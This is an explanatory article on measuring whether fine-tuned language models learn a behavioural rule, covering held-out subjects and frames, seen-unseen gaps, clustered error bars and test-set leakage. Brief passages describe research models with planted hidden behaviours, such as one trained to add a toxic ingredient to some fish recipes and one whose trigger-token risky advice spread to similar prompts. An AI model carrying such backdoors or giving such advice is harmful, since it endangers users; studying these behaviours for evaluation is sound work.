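# Held-out subjects and task frames in the evaluation of fine-tuned language models

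## What a trained behaviour is and how a set of test prompts measures it

A language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Developers first train it on a very large body of writing (pretraining), then on a much smaller set of chosen examples (fine-tuning). Fine-tuning turns a general text predictor into an assistant that answers questions, keeps to a format or declines certain requests. Researchers also use it to give a model one particular habit. To find out whether the model has learned this, they send it a fixed set of test prompts and count the answers that show the habit.

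That count depends heavily on the choice of prompts. A model can answer a prompt correctly because it has learned the general behaviour, or because it was trained on that prompt or one much like it. To tell these cases apart, evaluators hold out some material, excluding it from the training data and from anything used to write that data. They can hold out subjects, meaning the things prompts are about, and task frames, meaning the kinds of request in which the subjects appear.

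### Fine-tuning on example conversations

The examples are usually short conversations, each with a user's message and the answer the model should give. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the chat template, which joins the messages into one string and marks each one as coming from the system (general instructions), the user or the assistant. The model can then predict the next piece of text, as it did in pretraining.

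*Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) sets out the training objective. Let x stand for everything before the answer, and y₁, …, yₙ for the tokens of the answer, a token being a word or part of a word. Fine-tuning starts from the pretrained parameters, the numbers inside the model that determine its output, and changes them so as to increase

log Pr(y | x) = log Pr(y₁ | x) + log Pr(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log Pr(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

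over all the examples together. The sum covers the tokens of the answer only. *Command A* (2025), the company Cohere's technical report on its model of that name, describes the same practice, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a reason for it: training on the prompt's own tokens wastes effort and can make a model memorise prompts.

A model can still memorise in some ways when the prompt is left out of the sum, because each answer depends on its prompt x. Suppose the training answer to a prompt about otters ends with a question. A parameter change that links otters with closing questions raises log Pr(y | x), and so does one that links all living things with closing questions. The formula does not favour the general link over the particular one.

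### A rule and the items that test it

A behavioural rule has a condition and a response, which *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) calls the trigger and the reaction. The paper uses model organisms, which are models trained to show a chosen behaviour so that researchers can study it. One family of these models mentions submarines whenever the conversation turns to military matters. The condition can also be a single odd marker in the prompt, like the one that makes a model answer entirely in French in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026). It can even be the tone of the prompt. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026), a model quotes the villain Voldemort when a prompt gushes about Harry Potter, but not when the prompt merely raises the topic.

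The running example uses a simpler rule. An answer about a living thing ends with a question, and an answer about a manufactured object ends with a statement. The example has 60 subjects, half of them living things (otters, herons, oak trees) and half manufactured objects (staplers, kettles, bicycles). It also has 12 task frames, such as "explain X to a child" or "write a dictionary entry for X". Each combination of a subject and a frame is an item, such as "explain otters to a child", so the full set has 60 × 12 = 720 items.

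Half of the 720 items are trigger items, which are about living things and so meet the rule's condition. A model passes a trigger item by ending its answer with a question. The other 360 are control items, which are about objects and do not meet the condition. The test needs control items because a model that ended every answer with a question would pass all 360 trigger items.

Control items can be close to the condition or far from it. The staplers are close because they appear in exactly the same frames as the otters. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* includes such near misses in the training data, in about the same number as the trigger examples, to sharpen the boundary. For their control test, Szablewski and colleagues instead took 1,000 general-purpose prompts and removed any that touched on the trigger's domain. Distant controls like these can show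 whether a habit has spread to ordinary conversation, but they reveal little about whether the model correctly distinguishes the condition from similar cases.

### From answers to a rate

A battery is the fixed set of items on which researchers score a model. The model answers each item, and a grader decides whether the answer shows the rule's response. The rule expression rate is the share of answers that show it, calculated separately for trigger items and control items. A model that has learned the rule in the running example should have a rate close to 100% on trigger items and close to 0% on control items.

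For this rule, the grader can be an exact check, a few lines of code that look at the last character of the answer. Whoever writes the check must decide in advance whether to count an answer that closes with a question and then adds "Happy to tell you more!" Many behaviours have no such surface mark, so a second language model judges the answers instead. *AuditBench* (2026), a benchmark of models with hidden behaviours, prompts its judge to consider supporting evidence, contradictions and missed opportunities, then give a whole-number score from 0 to 10. To turn such scores into a rate, someone has to choose a cut-off.

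The judge can also make errors. Szablewski and colleagues compared their judge's decisions with labelled answers, 500 from trigger prompts and 500 from control prompts for each behaviour. The judge agreed with the labels 99.2% of the time on planted falsehoods about baking cakes, but only 88.6% of the time on a preference for Italian food, which is more a matter of opinion. The food models showed their preference in only about 9 to 15% of answers to trigger prompts, so an error rate of this size matters much more for them than it would for a behaviour that appears in most answers. As another safeguard, Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Couplings*, had two further models grade the same answers and obtained consistent results.

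The rate after training also has to be compared with the rate before it. One of the base models that Szablewski and colleagues used already mentioned submarines in 20.7% of its answers to military prompts, and after one form of training it did so in 80.5%, so training accounts for only the difference of about 60 percentage points. Each rate comes from one answer to each of 435 trigger prompts, so its standard error is about two percentage points. Hahm and colleagues instead randomly sampled ten answers to each of ten questions, which gave 100 answers per behaviour. Repeated sampling makes the estimate for those ten questions more precise, but it cannot show how the model would answer other questions.

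An experiment of this kind uses three sets of data. Researchers fine-tune the model on the training data, use the validation data to compare versions and choose settings such as the length of training, and score the model on the test data once those choices are final. The validation and test data have to be separate because a version chosen for its high score on certain items will tend to score better on those items than on others. Szablewski and colleagues adjusted the learning rate and the amount of data until their models matched on a validation set, then reported the rates from a different set of prompts.

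### Three models that agree on every training item

Suppose the person who wrote the training data in the running example used 40 of the subjects, 20 living things and 20 objects, and eight of the frames. Poems and bedtime stories seemed to suit animals, and dictionary entries and lists of facts seemed to suit appliances, so the writer unintentionally put the living things in only four of the frames and the objects in the other four. Each subject appears in four frames, which makes 160 training items. Fine-tuning on them could produce three quite different models.

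The rule model's ending depends on whether the subject is alive. The stored-ending model has in effect a list of 40 subjects, each with its own ending (a question for otter, a statement for stapler), and no link between otters and other animals. The frame-cue model ends poems with a question and dictionary entries with a statement, whatever the subject. All three give the right ending on all 160 training items.

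| Model | Poem about otters (in training) | Dictionary entry for a stapler (in training) | Dictionary entry for a heron (new subject, new pairing of kind and frame) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule model | question | statement | question |
| Stored-ending model | question | statement | no stored ending, so probably a statement, as before fine-tuning |
| Frame-cue model | question | statement | statement |

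The heron item separates the rule model from the other two because training used neither that subject nor a living thing in that frame. The 720 items fall into four groups, depending on whether training used the subject, the frame, both or neither.

Generalisation here means that a model gives the rule's response to items outside the training data because those items meet the rule's condition. Memorisation means that it gives the response to training items because it has stored something about those particular items. The frame-cue model fits neither description well, because it extends a pattern to new subjects but the pattern is the wrong one.

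Other researchers use "memorisation" for something narrower. In *Exploring Memorization in Fine-tuned Language Models*, Zeng, Li and colleagues (2023) gave fine-tuned models the opening of a training text and used a plagiarism detector to check whether the output contained the rest, either word for word, paraphrased or condensed. They found it in 20.7% of cases for a summarising model and in none for a model that classified film reviews as positive or negative. The zero is weak evidence about stored endings, because a one-word verdict can hardly reproduce a passage, yet a model could have stored a verdict for every review it trained on. Similarly, the stored-ending model could write a new paragraph about otters each time and still produce its closing question from memory.

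### Berko's invented words

The idea of testing whether a learner knows a rule by using material they cannot have met comes from the study of children's speech. A child who gives "witches" as the plural of "witch" may have memorised the word. Berko (1958), in *The Child's Learning of English Morphology*, reasoned that a child who gives "gutches" as the plural of the made-up word "gutch" must have learned a general rule, because the child has never heard "gutches".

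She made up words that follow the sound patterns of English and had them illustrated on a set of 27 cards, which also included a few real words for comparison. The best-known card shows a bird-like animal. The experimenter read out that this was a wug and that now there were two of them, then left the child to finish the sentence "There are two ...". Other cards tested past tenses, possessives and other forms. Nineteen preschool children aged four to five and 61 first-graders aged five and a half to seven answered the whole test. Twelve adults, all college graduates, supplied the standard for a correct answer.

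The children did very well on some plurals and badly on others. When shown a "wug", 91% gave the plural "wugs", and between 79% and 86% gave the right plural for "lun", "tor", "heaf" and "kra". English also has a longer plural ending, the extra syllable in "glasses", which follows sounds like s and ch. On words that take this ending, 91% of the children produced "glasses", but only 36% produced "tasses" for the invented "tass", which differs from "glass" only in its opening sounds, and 28% gave the right plural for "niz". Most of the wrong answers repeated the singular, and 62% of the children said "one tass, two tass", apparently with full confidence. The past tense showed the same gap between real and invented words, with 73% correct on "melted" and 33% on "motted".

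Berko concluded that children do have rules, but that these are simpler than adults' rules and do not yet include the longer ending. If she had tested that ending only on "glasses", she would have concluded that nine in ten children had the rule, when only about a third could apply it to a new word. This 55-point difference is an early example of a seen-unseen gap, which is the score on familiar items minus the score on comparable new ones.

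She was also careful about what a correct answer to a new word proves. English does not allow an s sound directly after the g of "wug", so a child who knows only that some hissing sound marks the plural will say "wugs" correctly without choosing between s and z. "Kra", "tor" and "lun" are better evidence because either sound can follow them. An invented word rules out memory of that word, but it may not rule out other shortcuts.

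### The same test on language models

Linguists have since adapted the method to language models. *Community size rather than grammatical complexity better predicts Large Language Model accuracy* (2025) asked people and models to form plurals for 30 invented words. With a model, an experimenter can sometimes check the training data directly. *Derivational Morphology Reveals Analogical Generalization in Large Language Models* (2024) confirmed that its invented adjectives, and both nouns that one might form from each, never occurred in the Pile, the text collection used to train the model GPT-J. It then compared GPT-J's preferences with those of a program that applies rules and a program that copies the most similar known words. It concluded in favour of analogy, so success on new words need not mean that a model has a rule in the strict sense.

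Real models may also fall between the pure types. In *Frequency Effects on Syntactic Rule Learning in Transformers*, Wei, Garrette and colleagues (2021) tested whether the older language model BERT was more like a rule learner or an item-specific learner, which works like a look-up table. BERT had to choose between verb forms such as "add" and "adds". On natural sentences, it erred in 3.3% of cases when the noun and verb had occurred together in its training data, and in 8.8% when they never had. The error rates for a simple table of noun-verb pairs were 22.9% and 50.0%. BERT was therefore far from a look-up table, but familiar pairs did help it. Word frequency mattered more. On nonsense sentences, the error rate was 2.2% when the correct form was at least 16 times as common as its rival, and 62.5% when the rival was at least 16 times as common. Wei and colleagues settled on a mixed account,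 in which BERT has the rule but misjudges some words and sometimes fails to override strong learned preferences for particular verb forms.

*Exemplar Retrieval Without Overhypothesis Induction* (Cacioli, 2026) describes very small models (3.4 to 25.6 million parameters) that are much closer to the stored-ending and frame-cue models. Cacioli trained them from scratch on artificial sentences in which every object name went with a fixed shape. The models chose the right shape 100% of the time for trained names and about 51% of the time for new names, where guessing gives 50%. In a variant with two families of objects, accuracy on one family was 98 to 100% when the test item kept that family's sentence frame, and 14 to 24% when it gave the name alone. The models were apparently following the frame, although Cacioli allows that they may have fallen back on a default from the other family.

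His result for new names is harder to interpret. Each question asked which of two shapes belonged to a name the model had not encountered before, and he mentions no sentence in these items that would have indicated the answer. If there was none, a learner that had fully learned that names go with shapes would also have scored 50%. A new item can test a rule only if the rule, together with the information the learner already has, determines the answer. Berko's items meet that requirement because the last sound of "tass" determines its plural. The heron item meets it too, provided that the model learned in pretraining that a heron is alive.

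## Why reused training items give a misleading score

A battery that mixes items from the training data with new ones produces an average of two rates, which can be far apart. Suppose a battery has N trigger items, and a share r of them also appear in the training data. Let m be the rule expression rate on these reused items and g the rate on the new ones. The model then shows the response on m·rN reused items and g·(1 − r)N new items. Adding the two and dividing by N gives

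observed rate = r·m + (1 − r)·g

If 60% of the test items are reused from training, and the model shows the response on 95% of those but only 35% of the new ones, the observed rate is 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.35 = 0.71. That is about twice the chance that the model follows the rule on a new prompt.

Subtracting g from both sides shows that the error is r(m − g), the share of reused items times the seen-unseen gap. Here it is 0.6 × 0.6, or 36 points. Reuse doesn't distort the score when the gap is zero, but a researcher can confirm that only by scoring reused and new items separately. The overall score isn't enough to calculate g. If a researcher knows that r is 0.6 and assumes that the model does at least as well on reused items as on new ones, a score of 71% shows only that g is between 27.5% and 71%.

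The error can also put two models in the wrong order. A second model that scores 65% on reused items and 60% on new ones gets 63% on the same battery. This is eight points lower than the first model's score, although the second model is 25 points better on new items.

A rate m close to 100% is realistic. In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) trained eight small neural networks directly on the test items of MNIST-1D, an artificial digit-recognition task, and all eight scored 100%. The same designs scored between 54% and 65% on test items when trained properly. If 60% of the test items had been in the training data, then by the formula the weakest network would have scored about 82% and the strongest about 86%, shrinking a real difference of 11 points to four.

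### Four groups of items

The formula covers only items that are entirely reused or entirely new, but an item can be partly new. In the running example, suppose the evaluator holds out 20 of the 60 subjects (ten living things and ten objects) and four of the 12 frames. The 720 items then fall into the four groups below. As described earlier, the writer of the training data put living things in four of the eight training frames and objects in the other four. Each cell gives the percentage of answers that end with a question, first on trigger items and then on control items. When nothing the model learned in fine-tuning applies to an item, the model is assumed to end its answer with a statement, as it did before fine-tuning.

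| Group | Items | Rule model | Stored-ending model | Frame-cue model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and frame both seen | 320 | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 | 50 / 50 |
| Only the frame new | 160 | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Only the subject new | 160 | 100 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 50 / 50 |
| Both new | 80 | 100 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |

The group of 320 needs a further split because half of its items are the training items themselves, and all three models get every one of those right. The other half pair a familiar subject with a familiar frame in a new combination, such as a dictionary entry for otters, and the frame-cue model gets all of them wrong. A model that had memorised whole items would also fail on the new pairings, because it would have stored an ending for its training poem about otters but not one for otters in general.

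Items with a new frame test whether the behaviour carries over to a kind of request that was not in training. The frame-cue model fails them, but the stored-ending model passes because it only needs to recognise the otter. The stored-ending model fails items with a new subject. The 80 items with both a new subject and a new frame give the best estimate of g for an entirely unfamiliar prompt, since remembering a subject or frame from training cannot help. They are less useful for working out what went wrong, because the two faulty models score the same on them.

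If the evaluator pools all 720 items, the stored-ending model has a rate of 67% on trigger items and 0% on control items. The 67% follows from the mixture formula with r = 2/3, m = 1 and g = 0, but the pooled rates make the model look as if it has mostly learned the rule.

Biologists use the same division when they predict whether two things interact. *An integration of deep learning with feature embedding for protein–protein interaction prediction* describes three classes of test pair, depending on whether both, one or neither of the proteins appear in the training data. Pairs of a drug and a protein fall into four groups, because either the drug or the protein can be the new one. In *Toward more realistic drug–target interaction predictions*, Pahikkala, Airola and colleagues (2014) measured how often a model put two such pairs in the right order of binding strength, so guessing scores 50%.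 On one dataset the model scored 88.3% when it had seen both the drug and the protein, 86.1% when only the protein was new, 74.8% when only the drug was new and 67.0% when both were new. A study that held out only proteins would have found a loss of just 2.2 percentage points.

That dataset had 68 drugs and 442 proteins. In another, with 1,421 drugs and 156 proteins, predictions were worse for new proteins than for new drugs. A model seems to do worst on new items of whichever type had fewer training examples. If the same holds for fine-tuned language models, eight training frames support generalisation less well than 40 training subjects, and evaluators should not treat holding out frames as less important than holding out subjects.

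Some researchers consider this kind of division too strict. Ahmadian, Paoli and Montazeri (2026), in *Reliable evaluation and learning in multi-input biological association prediction*, point out that keeping every component of a test item out of training wastes a lot of data, especially when an item has three or more components. They were concerned with a shortcut much like the stored endings. In ordinary test sets, a crude predictor that used only how often a protein had interacted before, and no information about the drug, did about as well as advanced models. They left familiar components in the test but balanced it so that each drug and each protein appears in about as many positive pairs as negative ones. The crude predictor's performance then fell to nearly chance level.

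In the running example, the full battery already balances the frames. Each contains 30 living things and 30 objects, so the frame-cue model cannot score well. Balancing cannot work for subjects. An otter is always alive, so there is no control item about otters to compare with the trigger items, and only new subjects can reveal a stored ending. Held-out data is also easier to replace here, because a researcher can write another prompt in a minute, whereas Ahmadian and colleagues depend on laboratory measurements.

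### Control items and habits that spread too far

Testing on held-out subjects and frames detects habits that are too narrow, but not habits that are too broad. A model that ends every answer with a question, even when the prompt should not trigger one, passes all 200 trigger items with a new subject or frame, including the 40 where both are new.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives the general reason why those 40 passes don't help tell the two models apart. Kaur discusses red-teaming, the practice of trying to provoke harmful output, and measures the evidence in a result by its likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the result if one hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the other is. If an attack succeeds 90% of the time against both safe and unsafe models, the ratio is 1 whether it succeeds or fails, so the test provides no evidence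 about which kind of model it is. If the attack succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones, a single failure multiplies the odds that the model is safe by nine.

The rule model and the always-question model are equally likely to end an answer about a new animal with a question, so the likelihood ratio for every trigger item is 1. Answers about new objects distinguish the two models. If the rule model ends an answer about a new kettle with a statement 95% of the time and the always-question model does so 5% of the time, one answer ending in a statement favours the rule model by 19 to 1.

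Evaluators therefore have to read the two rates together. The share of correct endings is a poor substitute, because the always-question model and a model that fine-tuning has not changed both get 50%. In the table, the frame-cue model ends 50% of its answers with a question both on trigger items with new subjects and on items about objects. The first rate alone could be mistaken for half-learned behaviour.

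Behaviours do spread beyond the cases they were trained on. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* trained one model to add a toxic ingredient to about 30% of its fish recipes and keep its other recipes harmless. The model also gave other kinds of dangerous advice when a prompt mentioned the sea. Control items that only asked for meat and vegetable recipes would probably have missed this, because the training data had kept those recipes harmless. The paper also fine-tuned a clean model on 3,300 ordinary examples with no planted behaviour, which is a useful comparison because some responses may appear after any fine-tuning.

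*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) reports a similar failure with a much more exact condition. The researchers trained a model to give risky advice when an invented token was present, intending the token to confine the behaviour to those prompts. The model also misbehaved without the token when its instructions resembled the training prompt, for example by telling it that it was in quarantine mode. Replacing the token with English synonyms or negating the instruction that contained it often failed to stop the behaviour, though the strength of the effect varied widely between training runs. Before the risky-advice training, the same cues had produced misaligned answers at most 2% of the time. Control items for a rule like this should include prompts that closely resemble the trigger as well as ordinary prompts.

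### Why 80 items are not 80 independent observations

The 80 items with both a new subject and a new frame use only 20 subjects, each in four frames. If a model treats coral as a kind of rock, it will probably give the wrong ending in all four frames, and the evaluator will count one mistake four times.

Psychologists who study language have also faced this problem. Clark pointed out in 1973 that the words in an experiment are a sample from all the words the experimenter could have used (summarised in seminar slides by Schuurman, 2011). Many researchers analysed their results as though those words were the whole language. Forster and Dickinson later simulated such experiments in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*. When an analysis allowed for chance variation among only the participants or only the words, the false positive rate could in extreme cases be ten or more times the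 intended rate.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, applies the same idea to language models. He treats the questions in an evaluation as draws from a much larger, unseen population of questions, and the score as an estimate of the average over that population. A claim that a model has learned a rule is a claim about that population. The uncertainty in the score depends on the number of independent draws, and when questions come in groups, the unit drawn is the group.

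The size of the correction follows from a short calculation, which *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) sets out for repeated answers. Let each answer be correct with probability s, so that its variance is s(1 − s), and let ρ be the correlation between two answers about the same subject. The number of correct answers among the k items for one subject has a variance made up of k single variances and k(k − 1) covariances, each equal to ρ·s(1 − s). The total is

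k·s(1 − s)·[1 + (k − 1)ρ]

The factor in brackets is the design effect, a term from survey statistics. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) traces the term to Kish in 1965. Dividing the number of items by the design effect gives the effective sample size, which is the number of independent items that would be equally informative. With k = 4 frames and ρ = 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 3 × 0.3 = 1.9, so 80 items have an effective sample size of about 42. If the share of correct endings is near 50%, the 95% interval extends about 15 points either way. Treating the items as independent would give 11 points.

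These figures combine trigger and control items. The separate rate for each type is based on only 40 items from ten subjects, or about 21 effective items, so the margin around a rate near 50% grows to 21 points. Rare errors on control items are also easy to miss. Kaur calculates that an evaluator needs 299 independent prompts with no failures to rule out a failure rate of 1% with 95% confidence. By the same calculation, no failures on 21 effective control items is compatible with a true failure rate of up to 13%.

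The value of 0.3 is only an illustration, and real values vary widely. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) audited Google's Gemini models for sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. *Who Gets Named* (2026) studied when language models name individual people in their answers. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026) is a benchmark of industrial maintenance questions, generated in batches from formal maintenance rules.

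| Evaluation | What the answers share | ρ | Design effect | Effective sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Granularity Gap* | a prompt (about 25 answers each) | 0.17 | 5.15 | 1,716 of 8,830 |
| *Who Gets Named* | a prompt (20 answers each) | 0.26 | 5.90 | 407 of 2,400 |
| *DiagnosticIQ* | a maintenance rule (about 45 questions each) | 0.90 | about 40 | about 130 |

The maintenance benchmark most resembles a battery built from subjects and frames, because its questions are variations on a common source. At an accuracy of 75%, its margin of error rose from 1.2 points to 7.5 after the correction. When the researchers counted each maintenance rule as one observation, the differences within the four closest pairs of leading models were no longer statistically significant. The sycophancy audit treated its answers as independent, and its authors acknowledge that their published intervals are too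 narrow by a factor of about 2.3. Every main effect kept the same direction in a clustered analysis, however.

An evaluator does not have to guess ρ. Miller gives a formula for the clustered standard error that works directly from the scores. It takes the ordinary squared standard error and adds a term for every pair of items in the same cluster:

SE² = SE²(ordinary) + (1/n²) · Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)

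Here n is the number of items, s̄ is the average score, and the sum covers all ordered pairs of different items i and j that share a cluster. If scores on items about the same subject tend to be above or below average together, the products are mostly positive and the error grows. Miller found that the clustered error was about three times the ordinary one on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, but only 10% larger on RACE-H, another reading test. Software such as *evalci* (2026) is designed to run this kind of analysis on tables of item scores.

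The design effect also means that adding subjects increases the effective sample more than adding frames does. Putting the 20 new subjects into all 12 frames would triple the number of items to 240, but the design effect would rise to 4.3 and the effective sample would be only 56. Doubling the subjects to 40 and keeping four frames would take 160 items and give an effective sample of 84. With ρ = 0.3, the effective sample from 20 subjects can never exceed 20/0.3, or about 67, independent items, however many frames the evaluator adds.

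Frames are a sample too, and in this battery they are a very small one. Every subject appears in every frame, an arrangement known as a crossed design, so an item shares something with the other items about its subject and also with the other items in its frame. If J subjects and K frames are both random samples, the variance of the average score is

(subject variance)/J + (frame variance)/K + (remaining variance)/(JK)

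Suppose subjects account for 30% of the variance, as before, and frames for only 10%. With 20 subjects and four frames, the margin for a score near 50% becomes 21 points, and the frames contribute more than half of the variance in the score. An evaluator making a claim about only these four frames can leave out the middle term, which brings the margin back to about 15 points. Four frames are too few to support a precise claim about new task frames in general.

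When a formula becomes awkward, an evaluator can estimate the interval by resampling. The computer draws 20 subjects at random from the 20 in the test, allowing repeats, keeps all four items for each subject drawn, and calculates the rate. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. The computer should draw living things and objects separately, so that each repetition has ten of each. *Who Gets Named* used this method with 10,000 draws of whole prompts. Drawing single items would split up each subject's items and make the interval too narrow again. The method works less well for frames, because four frames are too few to show how much frames in general vary.

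Crossing makes some comparisons more precise. If two models answer the same items, an evaluator can subtract one score from the other item by item, which cancels out much of the variation in difficulty. *Who Gets Named* notes that widening the error by the design effect would be a mistake for such a comparison, since the clustering improves its precision. In Miller's example, two models' scores have equal variance and a correlation of 0.5, so by his formula pairing the items cuts the variance of the difference by half (he states a third, an arithmetic slip). Pairing also helps when comparing a fine-tuned model with its base model, or familiar frames with new frames on the same subjects. It does not help when comparing familiar subjects with new ones, because otters and herons are different animals and can't be paired.

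### How repeated testing leaks the test set

A test set can lose its value even if none of its text enters the training data. Suppose a researcher fine-tunes 20 versions of a model, each with a true accuracy of 50% at choosing the correct ending, scores them all on the same 80 items, and reports the best score. If the versions' chance errors are independent, each score has a standard error of 5.6 points, and the highest of the 20 will on average be about 60%. The chosen version scored highest by chance, so it would average 50% on new items.

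Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) explain in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* that a score on held-out data is a valid estimate because the model does not depend on those data, and that choosing a model by its held-out score creates a dependence. Standard corrections for multiple comparisons can deal with this when the researcher has fixed the list of versions in advance. The problem is harder when the choice is adaptive, meaning that each new version depends on the results of earlier ones. For example, a researcher who sees that the model fails on dictionary entries and so writes more training examples in a dry, factual style has passed information from the test to the training data, although the two still share no text.

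A separate validation set keeps this dependence out of the test set, which is not used until the end. In the running example, the two sets need different subjects because a validation score on herons would give some information about every other item on herons.

Dwork and colleagues also designed a method for researchers who must reuse a holdout set. The analyst accesses the held-out data only through their algorithm, Thresholdout, which compares the model's average score on the training data with its average on the holdout. If the two are close, the analyst learns only that they are close. If they differ, the algorithm returns the holdout average with random noise added. Each reply reveals so little about the holdout that the analyst can ask a very large number of questions without overfitting to it, provided that overfitting does not occur too often. The guarantee depends on the number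 of held-out samples and requires them to be independent, but the items in a battery of 80 clustered items are not independent.

The measured damage from reuse is often much smaller than the theory allows. Fregonara and colleagues compared tuning on a validation set with tuning on the test set, using 36,000 models trained on two image and three language tasks. Each search tried 30 combinations of settings. On the three tasks they report in detail, tuning on the test set raised the average score by between 0.1 and 1.6 percentage points, usually less than the variation between repeated runs. The ranking of the models hardly changed. One reason is that the same settings tended to score best on both sets. In 48% of the runs on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, tuning on the test set gained nothing, nearly always because both methods had chosen the same model. *Simple Meta-Learning for HPO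 and CASH Using Performance Representations* (2026), a study of automatic tuning methods, also found only minor differences between validation and test results, but kept the two sets separate as a precaution.

A behavioural battery may not be as safe. Fregonara and colleagues ran a small number of trials and used a random search, in which no trial depends on earlier results. They name both as limits of their study. A person who reads the failures and rewrites the training data is far more adaptive. The tuning gain was also larger on their small language tasks than on the photographs, and a battery of 80 items is smaller still. Pahikkala and colleagues found serious inflation when they had only 500 drug-protein pairs and let the procedure choose from a very large set of input features. The score used for choosing kept rising above the model's performance on 10,000 separate pairs. The score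 from a nested procedure, which made the choices on one part of the data and measured performance on another, stayed close to that performance.

### When familiar items belong in a test

The textbook rule against tuning on the test set, and a similar rule against testing on training items, are sound for the headline score. Applied to every measurement, they would rule out some useful ones. For example, Fregonara and colleagues trained networks on their own test items to find out how far overfitting could go. This did no harm because they reported the score as an upper limit and not as a result.

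A score on reused items can also show whether training took effect. If a model ends only 35% of its answers about new animals with a question, it may have memorised the training subjects, or it may have hardly learned anything. A rate of 95% on the training items points to memorisation, while 38% suggests that training was too short or that something went wrong with the data. In the second case, the researcher should fix the problem before drawing any conclusion about generalisation.

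The reused items are also needed to calculate the seen-unseen gap, but the unseen items must be comparable to them. For the trigger items in the running example, the natural comparison is between the 20 trained living things in their four training frames and the ten new living things in the same four frames. With rates of 95% and 35%, and ρ = 0.3 as before, the gap is 60 points with a margin of about 21 points, so the gap is large enough to be convincing. A true gap of 15 points would be hard to distinguish from noise. A gap of zero would not rule out a problem, because the frame-cue model scores 100% on both sets of items. Detecting that model requires the new pairings and the control items.

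For some uses, familiar items are the right test. Pahikkala and colleagues note that the choice of test should follow from the intended use, and that a researcher filling in missing entries in a table of known drugs and proteins needs a model that works on exactly those. Similarly, if an assistant will only answer questions about a shop's 40 products, its developer can fairly test it on those products, preferably with new wordings from customers, as long as the rate is reported for those products and not for the rule.

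## How subjects and task frames are divided before any text is generated

In most of the studies below, another language model, the generator, writes the training examples following a researcher's instructions. The evaluator should divide the subjects and frames before the generator starts, because links between training and test text are hard to find and remove once the text exists.

### The procedure on the running example

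1. List every candidate subject and every candidate frame.
2. Group near-synonyms and close relatives into families. Otters and sea otters form one family of subjects, and "explain X to a child" and "describe X to a five-year-old" form one family of frames. If the first list has 70 names in 60 families, keeping one name from each gives the 60 subjects of the example.
3. Sort the families of subjects by the rule's condition, 30 living things and 30 manufactured objects.
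4. Assign whole families at random, using a recorded seed (the number that starts a random-number program). Ten living things, ten objects and four frames go to the test side.
5. Freeze the lists in a dated file that nobody edits afterwards.
6. Generate the training text from the 40 training subjects and eight training frames, pairing every subject with every frame. Generate the test text in a separate run.
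7. Keep held-out names out of the instructions and worked examples for the training run.
8. Check the two finished sets against each other for overlap.
9. Publish the lists and the seed, with any other names for each subject, as *IRC-Bench* (2026) does.

Pairing every training subject with every training frame removes the frame cue described earlier. Sorting subjects by condition before dividing them keeps the test balanced between living things and objects. In a random draw of 20 subjects from all 60 without sorting, the numbers of each would differ by four or more about 41% of the time. *Not Safe for All* (2026), a study of safety filters for image generators, sorted its prompts into 20 safety categories before dividing them and put between 9.7% and 10.4% of each category in the test.

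Recording a seed does not guarantee that the same division can be reproduced. *Label-Wording Augmentation in a Typed-Decision Encoder* (2026) compared two releases of a classification model whose tasks all drew random numbers from one stream. The newer release added label wordings to one task, which used up extra numbers and gave every later task a different division. The first comparison showed a clear gain and two large regressions, but the two releases had different test data. The paper recommends seeding each division from the identity of what is being divided.

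In the running example, the evaluator could turn each family's name into a number with a hash function, a fixed calculation whose output looks random. Holding out the ten living things with the lowest numbers gives a random choice that depends only on the names. If someone adds badgers later, at most one of the ten changes.

The same paper describes a risk of relying on frozen files. The researchers confirmed that the training data on a remote machine matched a local copy exactly, but the local copy was out of date, so the training runs were missing some of the wordings they were supposed to include. It is safer to check for an expected difference, for example by searching the training file for "heron" and confirming that it doesn't appear.

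### Why dividing after generation is too late

Dividing finished prompts at random holds out wordings and almost nothing else. Suppose the generator writes three wordings of each of the 720 items, and the evaluator puts a random third of the 2,160 prompts into the test. For a given test prompt, the other two wordings are both in the test about one time in nine, so 89% of test prompts have at least one other wording of the same item in training. With k wordings of each item and a test share of t, the proportion is 1 − tᵏ⁻¹. A subject is even less likely to be held out. Otters appear in 36 prompts, and all 36 would have to land in the test for otters to count as new.

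*Not Safe for All* used six versions of each prompt (an original and five dialect paraphrases) and set aside about 10% of the data for testing. Splitting the versions individually at random would have left almost every test prompt with another version in the training set, so the researchers kept all six versions in the same set.

Related examples can share an answer as well as a question. *Small Is Enough* (2026) trained models to turn AI-edited text back into a particular person's style. Several helper models edited each paragraph, and the original paragraph was the correct answer for every edited version. The researchers divided the data by source paragraph because, if they had divided the rows at random, a model could have learned the exact target text in training and reproduced it in the test.

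This repair is possible after generation if every example carries a record of its source, but without one it is laborious and wasteful. *Leakage-aware calibrated decision-level fusion for mental-health text classification* (2026) used a collection of posts that mixed originals with rewritten versions, and had to infer each rewrite's parent by finding the most similar original in the same class. A search for near-identical wording removed close copies but left the paraphrases in place. The researchers then divided the 149,195 originals and assigned each rewrite to its parent's set, discarding any whose parent was in the validation or test set. The paper's totals imply that they discarded about 34,000 rewrites, or 30% of them. These rewrites would not have been needed if the originals had been divided before generation.

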